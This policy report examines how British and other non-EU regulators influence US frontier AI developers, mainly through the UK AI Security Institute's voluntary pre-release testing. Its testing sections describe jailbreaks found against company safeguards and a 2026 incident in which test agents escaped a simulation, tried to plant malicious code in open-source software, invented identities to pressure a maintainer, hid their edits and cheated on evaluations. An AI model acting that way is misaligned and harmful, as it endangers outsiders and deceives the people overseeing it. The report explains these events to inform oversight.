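# How far regulators outside the EU can reach US frontier AI developers

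## How a foreign rule can change a company's safety practice

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce computer code and answer questions on almost any subject. The leading US ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). People in most of the world use their models, and governments outside the United States want a say in how safe those models are. The best-known law on the subject is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Britain tests models by agreement with the developers, South Korea puts legal duties on them, Japan relies on guidance and publicity, and China requires companies to get permission before offering a service to the public. All of these governments face the same difficulty, which is that the companies are based in another country.

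### The life of a model

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. Further training on smaller, chosen sets of examples (fine-tuning) then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. The developer's staff often use the model before any customer does. The company or outsiders test it for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards. The company then decides whether to release it. After release, the model runs on the company's servers for a long period, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. In practice, companies skip steps, return to earlier ones, and update models already in service.

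Safety practice covers the training, testing, safeguards, security, internal use and release decisions that a developer applies to a model for all its users, or before it has any. For example, a company changes its safety practice when it tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon and delays the launch until the model refuses such requests. Local market conduct is what the company does only for users in one country, such as showing users in South Korea a notice that they are talking to a machine. The notice may help those users, but it doesn't change the model.

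### Writing a rule and enforcing it

A state can address a rule to almost anyone, and many laws claim to cover companies or acts outside the country that made them. Lawyers call this extraterritorial reach. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, applies to any organisation in the world that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour.

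Rules are harder to enforce against a foreign company because a state's officials have no powers in another state. A Korean or British inspector cannot inspect an office in California without American consent, and US courts traditionally do not collect fines for foreign governments. A regulator's options therefore depend on what the company has in the regulator's own country. Courts there can summon local staff, and officials can search a local office or seize money in a local bank account. If the company has none of these, the state can still cut it off from customers there by ordering internet providers and app stores to block the service. Some laws also require a foreign company to name a domestic representative, a person or firm inside the country who must answer to the regulator.

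A rule binds a company in law when a penalty applies to it, and in practice when refusing would be worse for the company than complying. Either can happen without the other. EU fines are a benchmark for a penalty that a large company would notice. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real GPAI Deadline*, the European Commission's AI Office has been able since that date to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

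### The Brussels effect

A rule can spread beyond its jurisdiction without being enforced there. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that the EU sets standards for much of the world without treaties or other governments' cooperation. She observed that companies that adapt a product to European rules often sell the adapted product everywhere. She calls this the de facto Brussels effect, and uses de jure for cases in which foreign governments copy the European law.

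In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gives five conditions that must all hold for a jurisdiction's rules to spread abroad. Its consumer market must be so large that few global companies would stay out of it. Its institutions must have the expertise and powers to make companies follow its rules. It must also want strict rules, unlike the United States, which Bradford says has the market and the institutions but for decades lacked the will. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move. Rules for consumer goods spread better than rules for finance because capital can leave a jurisdiction more easily than consumers can. Finally, production must be "non-divisible", meaning that the company would rather follow one standard everywhere than keep a strict version for one market and a loose version for the others.

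The theory depends mostly on that last condition, and Bradford gives several reasons why it might hold. The obstacle can be legal, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so an objection in Brussels can stop a merger altogether. It can be technical, when engineers cannot separate one market's data or service from another's, or economic, when separate versions are possible but lose the savings of scale. Reputation also plays a part, since a company may not want to tell some customers that it protects them less than others. But reputation can also discourage a company from applying a rule worldwide. China's rules on online speech are stricter than Europe's, yet Western technology companies do not apply them worldwide because, Bradford says, their customers elsewhere would find those rules unacceptable.

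Ten years after the first article, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the draft AI Act. They reduced it to two decisions. A company facing a strict new rule must decide whether to stay in the market, and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too or to keep two products. One product wins when it earns more outside the EU than a separate, non-compliant one would. In symbols:

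R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is the revenue from selling the compliant product outside the EU, and V₁ is the extra compliance cost of each sale, such as staff to oversee the system. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for the non-compliant product. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules separately, and D is the cost of running two products side by side. The fixed cost of meeting the European rule appears on neither side because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe. A rule that is expensive to meet once but nearly free to extend to other markets is therefore a good candidate for spreading.

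Siegmann and Anderljung argue that market structure matters as well as market size. Rules spread only through companies that sell in several countries. European chemicals rules changed practice abroad, while rules for the mostly regional metal industry did not. Rules also spread more easily in a market with few sellers, because the sellers can all adopt the same response and none falls behind. Google and Facebook both applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15 percent of the world AI market. Britain, Japan and South Korea each have far smaller economies than the EU, so a company loses less by staying out of any one of them.

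A company forks its product when it splits off a separate version to comply with a foreign rule. Forking late in development costs little. Tesla met a European rule on driver assistance by cutting back Autopilot in Europe through a software update, and it left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Adding a notice that a chatbot is a machine is a similar surface change. Forking early, such as by changing the data on which a model trains, means building and maintaining two models.

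### What later evidence shows

The best numbers come from privacy law. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis which found that 58 percent of popular websites offered US users two rights that the GDPR grants, the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. That is a large though incomplete spillover from a law that did not require sites to offer US users these rights.

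Governments seem to be copying the EU's AI rules less than they copied its privacy rules. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes a study that found only Canada and Brazil drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act, apart from Peru, which already had European-style laws.

Nobody has yet measured whether the AI Act changes what developers do outside Europe. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, considered it too early for such a test and asked instead whether Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect suits AI at all. He thinks it suits AI badly, for three reasons: AI's risks are uncertain and wide-ranging, while privacy risks were familiar; companies may welcome regulation because it builds trust in their products; and a few giants may not end up controlling the market. He expects regulators to borrow from one another as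 they learn, with no single rule-setter. The argument about market control is weaker for frontier models, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. If regulation does build trust, a worldwide change becomes cheaper for the company, which helps Bradford's case more than it hurts it.

Alex Engler raised a more damaging objection in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* in 2022. He expected a limited effect because, according to Crum, companies differ greatly in how well they can get round the requirements, separate their European business from the rest, or press for mild enforcement. If so, the theory cannot give one answer for all AI regulation and has to be applied to each duty separately.

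### Four options and their prices

A developer facing a foreign rule can ignore it and risk the penalty, leave the market or delay launching there, make a local version of its model, or change the model for everyone. If it behaves like an ordinary business, it will choose the cheapest option.

Suppose a US developer makes $200 million a year in profit in one country and $5 billion elsewhere (all figures here are invented). The country's regulator can fine it $50 million a year, and the company estimates a 60 percent chance of having to pay. Ignoring a rule would then cost the company $30 million a year on average, while leaving the country would cost it $200 million a year.

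The country now requires a visible label on every AI-generated image. Labeling images only for local users would cost the company 2 million in engineering and upkeep. Labeling them for all users would cost the same 2 million and lose another 5 million in profit from customers elsewhere who dislike the labels, so the company labels images only in that country.

Next the country requires developers to remove instructions for growing dangerous viruses from their training data. Training a separate model for that country would cost 300 million, plus 50 million for its own testing and upkeep. Filtering the data once, before a training run the company had already planned, would cost 10 million, and the slightly weaker model would reduce profit by another 10 million. This time the company changes the model for everyone, because doing so costs 20 million instead of 350 million.

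| Invented cost in the first year, millions of dollars | Content label | Duty on training |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rule | 30 | 30 |
| Leave the market | 200 | 200 |
| Make a local version | 2 | 350 |
| Change the model for everyone | 7 | 20 |

The result for the training duty changes easily with the assumptions. If the rule also covers a model that the company has already trained, changing it for everyone means retraining it for 320 million dollars, and the company ignores the rule. The company also ignores the rule if filtering removes so much useful science that it costs 150 million, since the average fine is only 30 million. If the fine were instead 3 percent of an invented turnover of 30 billion, it would be 900 million, or 540 million on average given the 60 percent chance of being fined. The company would then accept the 150 million cost and change its model. If filtering cost 250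 million, though, the company would leave the country, because the market is worth only 200 million to it. However large the fine, a company will not pay much more to stay in a market than the market is worth, unless it would also lose something elsewhere by leaving.

The company does not build a separate model in any of these variations, which is the main difference between the two duties. Under the labelling duty, the company complies in the regulator's country and changes little elsewhere, while under the duty on training it must make the change for everyone, refuse to comply, or leave that country's market.

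Real companies decide less mechanically than this. They also bargain, and a regulator that needs their cooperation may soften a rule before they have to choose among the four options. They can only guess how likely a fine is, and they can't put an exact figure on damage to their reputation.

### Why duties on the model resist borders

Much of a model's cost comes at the start, in training. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of 4.6 million dollars for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and a finding that the computation used to train leading models had doubled about every six months since around 2010. Once a model exists, serving another customer is comparatively cheap. Training a second model for one country gives up that advantage and divides the company's engineers and computers between two models.

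Other safety practices are hard to limit to one country for reasons that have little to do with scale. A thief who copies a model's weights from a data centre in one country has the model that serves all the others, so securing only the copies that serve Korean customers would leave the model exposed. If a company finds a dangerous ability while testing for a British agency, it would have to knowingly leave the flaw in place for other users to limit the fix to Britain. However, a rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale abroad does not cover the company's earlier internal use of the model in the United States.

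If a company can comply with a duty by fine-tuning a finished model a little further, or by filtering its answers, it can confine the change to one country at moderate cost. Siegmann and Anderljung treated it as an open empirical question how much of a model's behaviour developers can change at that late stage. Legal requirements can also lead a company to split its systems by country. China, India and Indonesia have laws that require companies to store or process certain data inside the country, and once a company has built a separate local system, the next local change costs less.

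A foreign reporting rule can also shape the reports a company gives regulators elsewhere. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team at a frontier developer preparing its first safety and security report under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The team can write a report for Europe alone, or one that regulators elsewhere can also read and accept. The second takes more work to prepare but saves work later. Neither requires a different model, unless the evaluations behind the report reveal a problem that the company feels bound to fix.

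### Five questions for any arrangement

Which of the four options a government makes cheapest depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Is there a legal duty? Without one the company faces no fine, and any pressure has to come from somewhere else, such as government contracts, reputation or the fear of a stricter law.
2. What does it cover? A duty to label output or appoint a representative concerns local market conduct. A duty to test, secure or retrain a model concerns safety practice.
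3. What does refusal cost? The answer includes the fine, the chance of having to pay it, and the loss of access to customers. A fine alone can be trivial: South Korea's AI Basic Act caps it at 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, which is less than the invented company would spend on its labels.
4. Can the company confine compliance to one country? If it can do so cheaply, it usually will.
5. Does the home government allow it? Washington can restrict what US companies share with foreign governments, and it can lean on those governments directly. According to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has linked relief from tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. Pressure of that kind can lower the price of ignoring a foreign rule. A US ban on sharing a model goes further, because a company that wants to hand it to a foreign tester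 may then be unable to do so lawfully.

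## Testing before release under voluntary agreements: the United Kingdom

No British law requires frontier developers to submit their models for testing. The leading US companies voluntarily let testers at the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examine many of their most capable models before release. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no regulatory powers. A company that refuses access pays no fine and keeps its British customers, so the arrangement lasts only while companies prefer to take part.

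### From Bletchley Park to the current agreements

The arrangement began in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI backed joint work on testing new models before and after release. Under *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's chair's statement from that session, each government would arrange outside tests of models "developed within their countries" and, where it safely could, share the results with countries where people would use them. Almost all the leading developers were American, so on a strict reading the US government was mainly responsible for testing, and Britain could examine their models only by invitation.

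At the summit Britain also launched its institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. (It took its present name in early 2025.) According to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, the government said from the start that the institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions. The government also warned that tests might not find the limits of a model's abilities or prove that safeguards work.

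In April 2024 AISI announced an agreement with the new US AI Safety Institute to test models jointly and to share model access, research and staff. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that June, and shared its results with the US institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The US institute didn't sign its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI until August. Those agreements weren't legally binding either, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their accounts of the tests in November and December 2024.

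### What the companies have promised

DSIT has since signed memoranda of understanding (written statements of intent) with three of the companies. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and the department agreed to continue their joint research on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. OpenAI committed to less that July. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), its work with the government "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. Neither company promised in these documents to provide a model before release.

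Google went further in December 2025, when it agreed in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum runs for 36 months but does not specify which models Google will share, how long before release, or with which safeguards removed.

Microsoft joined in May 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI would give their models to both US and British testers before release. The companies' commitments to the British testers may be narrower. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* and AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* both describe joint research between Microsoft and AISI on methods for evaluating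 dangerous abilities and safeguards.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. None contains a notice period or a penalty for leaving, so either side can stop at any time, including during the 36 months set in Google's memorandum.

AISI gets more access in practice than the companies have promised in public. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's memorandum did not require this access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, has told MPs that the institute "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The memoranda do not set out the terms of those arrangements, but DSIT signed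 them "without prejudice" to any binding agreements, which leaves room for separate contracts, for instance on confidentiality.

### One test, step by step

Companies often give AISI more access than a customer could buy. The best-documented example is AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. Whittaker, a lawyer summarising the companies' accounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, writes that OpenAI provided "helpful-only" versions of its models, which answer requests that the public version would refuse. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the automated monitor that watches for dangerous conversations. Testers want an unprotected version because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got round it.

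AISI sometimes receives a model that the company has not finished. In November 2025, for example, it reported on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A developer can keep changing a model after handing over a snapshot, so the results may not apply exactly to the released version.

AISI then measures what the model can do. Its simpler tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. The harder ones use cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through over many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. AISI runs a model through it several times and counts how often the model reaches the end.

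That count depends partly on how much computing AISI pays for. AISI limits the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, that each attempt can use. In its test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, performance kept improving up to the largest budget, 100 million tokens, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blogger's summary. A tester that could afford only a smaller budget would have measured weaker performance.

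To test safeguards, AISI needs the protected version of a model. Its specialists try to get past the model's filters and refusals, tell the company how they did it, and try again after the company has fixed the weaknesses. Companies have also shared live signals from their filters so testers could see which attempts were caught. AISI also tests agents, models that work through a task on their own, to see whether they break rules to finish it.

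AISI gives its findings to the developer. It shared some with its American counterpart in 2024, and British ministers also draw on them. The public sees only part of the results, in posts on AISI's website or in the system card, a document the developer publishes with a model to describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. None of the three memoranda specifies who must see a finding, how soon, or whether a company may ask for changes before AISI publishes it.

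The developer alone then decides whether to repair a fault, release the model with a warning or release it unchanged. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot even compel a company to share a model.

### Repairs to safeguards in 2025

The clearest changes followed AISI's work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences against misuse. AISI did this with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published in September 2025, gives two purposes for the work, informing governments about the risks and helping developers strengthen their systems.

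Anthropic let both agencies attack successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen conversations with Claude, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found ways to disguise forbidden requests. They also found universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. Whittaker reports that Anthropic responded by changing the architecture of its safeguards and closing particular gaps in the filters.

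AISI also tested the biological safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. It found more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI changed the product, the training of its filters and the way it enforces its usage rules. (OpenAI's fastest repair that year, of two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, followed a finding by CAISI, so it does not count as an effect of British testing.)

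Whittaker's summary does not describe any of these repairs as limited to Britain. This is unsurprising, since a developer that fixed a flaw only there would knowingly leave it in place for other users. The repairs therefore count as changes in safety practice.

AISI's contribution is harder to judge. The companies chose what to report, and the summary doesn't give the rate of successful attacks before and after the repairs. Because AISI worked on successive versions of the safeguards, the companies might have found some of the weaknesses without AISI. Still, a dozen weaknesses is a lot for an outside team to find if OpenAI's own testers had already caught nearly everything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its tests before release, although their source is the annual report of DSIT, AISI's own department.

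### The cyber tests of April and May 2026

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had improved further on capture-the-flag exercises and significantly on multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and completed The Last Ones, a cyber range, in 2 of 10 attempts. Only Mythos Preview had completed it before, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which also gave the GPT-5.5 result. GPT-5.5 failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News* relayed a claim that Mythos later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower for the first time, but could not confirm the figures.

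With only ten attempts each, two equally able models would still show a gap of 6 to 2 or wider by chance about one time in six. The ranges also had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI concluded that it would soon be unable to tell the best models apart using ranges without defences.

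The best-documented response to the Mythos Preview result came from British ministers, in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. They reported AISI's finding that the model was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any AISI had assessed before, and its estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. This kind of result can help companies and public bodies prepare their defences, but it doesn't identify a fault for the developer to repair. AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious use separately.

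### The July 2026 runs

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. It ran seven models through the exercise 122 times, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse for hacking, and given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 occasions, across 10 of the runs, when agents left the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

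In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and invented several online identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

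Mythos 5 agents overstepped in 9 of 43 runs and accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol agents overstepped in 1 of 35 runs and accounted for the other two. These rates are a poor basis for comparing the two models because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), its model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

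AISI was partly at fault. In some runs it had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. It also had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say for certain when an agent understood that its actions were real, or how likely such behaviour is outside tests.

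The first of these actions took place on 25 July, but AISI's security staff noticed only on 28 July, when data began leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of traffic. They stopped the runs within an hour. AISI has since begun adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It now also checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

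OpenAI learned of the incident from AISI on 3 August and published its response the next day. It promised to review its handling of outside tests, including how it agrees their scope, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a tester must stop. It announced no change to the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that customers use. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the versions AISI had tested were not available to the public. Days earlier, Anthropic had paused a different set of outside tests after finding that its models had broken into three real organisations during the testing.

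OpenAI's review concerns safety practice, since it covers tests of a model regardless of which country the tester or eventual customers are in. Its immediate benefit is to protect outsiders from the tests, but it does not make the model less likely to do things it is not permitted to do.

### GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. On 28 September it published a new evaluation that used simulations to test for the kind of unauthorised attack on open-source software that AISI had encountered in July. It found that Astra engaged in this kind of activity more often than earlier OpenAI models.

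OpenAI's own tests had given the opposite result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 of the more serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible because a model can misbehave less often across ordinary tasks but more often in one kind of difficult hacking task. An outside tester is useful here because it may test a situation that hardly affects the developer's average.

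OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections before release, but it attributed the decision to its own evidence. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further evaluations had led it to rate the model's cyber ability "Critical" under its internal safety rules, and that this level requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes these protections as part of the general launch and does not mention a special British version.

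AISI's supply-chain result appeared 25 days after the launch, too late to inform the first customers. AISI may have told OpenAI sooner, since it had tested Astra before release. OpenAI had meanwhile added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

### Release decisions

AISI's incident report, OpenAI's reply to it and Whittaker's summary of the 2025 work all describe repairs or promises to repair, but none describes a launch that a company postponed, narrowed or cancelled because of an AISI finding. This may still have happened, because companies have no duty to explain their launch dates and AISI does not publish everything it tells developers.

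A finding could also matter inside a company without changing a launch date. For example, a safety team that wants another week of testing has a stronger case if a government laboratory has just bypassed the company's filters. Testimony from the staff involved would be good evidence of this effect, but the same three documents contain none.

### Why companies take part

Companies say they gain expertise from the testing. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing for national security risks depends on technical and security knowledge held only by bodies such as AISI and CAISI and the government agencies they work with. This makes sense for biological and chemical weapons, where a company may not know which details would help an attacker and cannot ask the people who do. OpenAI's repairs to its biological safeguards fit this explanation.

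Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tested its most capable models with the AI Security Institute (AISI) since November 2023. In December 2025 it widened the partnership to include joint research, such as work on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Google would have had little reason to offer its data and researchers as well if it had only wanted the government's approval.

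Taking part in government tests also gives a company credibility and a say in future standards. According to Jackson, when OpenAI signed with the American institute in 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said he hoped the work would offer a framework for the rest of the world.

Business may be another motive. The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cover far more than safety. Google and DSIT planned to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and OpenAI and DSIT discussed data centres and the use of AI in public services. Google's memorandum rules out any advantage in government purchasing, but a company that hopes to sell to ministries still has reason to stay on good terms with them. Outsiders can't easily separate this motive from the wish for expertise.

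These explanations can be checked against Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Before the launch, the company let American bodies test the model but did not give it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. AISI was no less expert than in June, so something else must have outweighed what it offered. AISI is also easier to replace than it was in 2023, because companies can now get government expertise from CAISI and independent testing from private firms. Google already uses several such firms.

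### The cost of depending on goodwill

Critics can argue that a tester who needs an invitation will either soften its findings or lose access. The case of Mythos 5.1 shows that AISI can lose access. Later in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access only after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Narayan, who announced the restoration, said that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome is, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

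It is harder to establish whether AISI softens its findings, but it has reasons to be careful. DSIT, its parent department, wants the companies AISI tests to invest in Britain. OpenAI also pays about £5.6 million of the more than £27 million in AISI's Alignment Project, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The project makes grants for research on making AI systems behave as intended, so the money does not pay for AISI's tests of OpenAI's models. AISI is well funded in any case. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, though it gives no figure.

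AISI's recent publications are the best evidence against the charge of softness. In July 2026 it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In August it named the Anthropic and OpenAI models that had overstepped in its tests and admitted its own mistakes. On 28 September it published the unflattering comparison between Astra and earlier OpenAI models, without waiting for the end of the 17 days when its access to new models was in doubt.

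However, readers cannot tell from these publications what AISI left out or whether a company persuaded it to change the wording. Parliament has had difficulty looking into this too. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting. AISI also does not advise against releasing a model, which is the finding that would harm a developer most and put the most pressure on AISI's independence.

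Another reply is that goodwill produces better access than a legal order might. OpenAI gave AISI models without refusals and access to its monitor's reasoning, and the testers and engineers worked together through several rounds of fixes. A company that shares a model only because it must could hand over the minimum and argue about the rest. This is a reasonable guess, but Britain has not tried compulsion, so there is no direct comparison. The argument also does not apply to models that AISI never receives.

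AISI can still test publicly available models if a company denies it access to others. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. AISI also found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Britain would therefore still learn about frontier capabilities, but some months late, after the chance to fix a closed model before its launch had passed. In September, AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had given it only to approved organisations in the United States.

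## British proposals to make testing compulsory

When Anthropic left AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, ministers could ask for access but could not order it. British law gives nobody the power to demand access to a frontier model before release, to require a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) or to make a developer pause. That autumn, two parliamentary committees called for laws to create such powers. The government has so far considered a much smaller measure, a system for reporting serious AI incidents.

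### What British law can require now

Britain has no AI act. Developers must obey the same general laws as other companies, and of these, data protection law applies most directly to training models. It covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain, and the regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its AI on British users' Facebook and Instagram posts at the regulator's request. It went ahead that September after making it easier for users to object. The regulator could intervene only because the data came from people in Britain, and data protection law would not let it ask whether the finished model can help someone write malicious code.

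The Online Safety Act 2023 carries heavier penalties. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine an online service up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block it in Britain. The Act covers illegal and harmful content on services such as social networks and search engines, so it can apply to what a model produces for the public but not to how the developer tested the model. Ofcom began its investigation of images made with Grok under the Act. In April 2026 ministers sought powers to rewrite parts of the Act to deal with AI harms. Parliament could then have accepted or rejected the new rules but not amended them (Yan, 2026, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*).

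MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights examined these laws in a report of 14 September 2026. They found that the laws focus on the people who use AI rather than those who design it, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. They also found that regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block those that pose unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee asked for an AI act and a single statutory body to enforce it. The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights* that this body could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones.

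### The government's position before October 2026

In 2024 a committee of MPs reported that the new institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The Labour government elected that year promised a bill to make companies' voluntary agreements to submit models legally binding. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would introduce it within a year, but he did not. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reported a warning from Chi Onwurah, who chaired the MPs' technology committee, that the government might be delaying the bill to stay close to the Trump administration, which opposed AI regulation.

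The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defending the voluntary system to MPs on 8 July 2026. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a statute to obtain models before release, and that Britain was the only one with early access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain had won that access, he said, by building a testing body the companies valued, even though none of them was in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view". He argued that anyone who wanted a different mechanism would have to show that it produced a better outcome, but he did not rule out putting the arrangement on a statutory footing "at some point".

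Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that the access was not good enough. He said AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5 worked, and had only interim results from a compressed testing period for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee details of the evaluations. But he called Britain's ability to get models "very tenuous" and agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop their release. He added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either, and should concentrate on becoming harder to damage.

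That exchange took place in the last weeks of Keir Starmer's government. His successor, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT in July and moved several of its AI functions into a new office at the centre of government, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). Narayan kept the AI brief and gained a Cabinet seat. The policy did not change at first. On 6 August, just after AISI had disclosed that agents had escaped its tests, eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) still described the position Narayan had taken in July. It also raised a question any statute would have to settle: whether a compulsory test covers the model alone or also its tools, passwords and network connections. The agents in AISI's July runs could do what they did only because they had tools and a live internet connection, so a law covering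 only the model would miss much of the danger.

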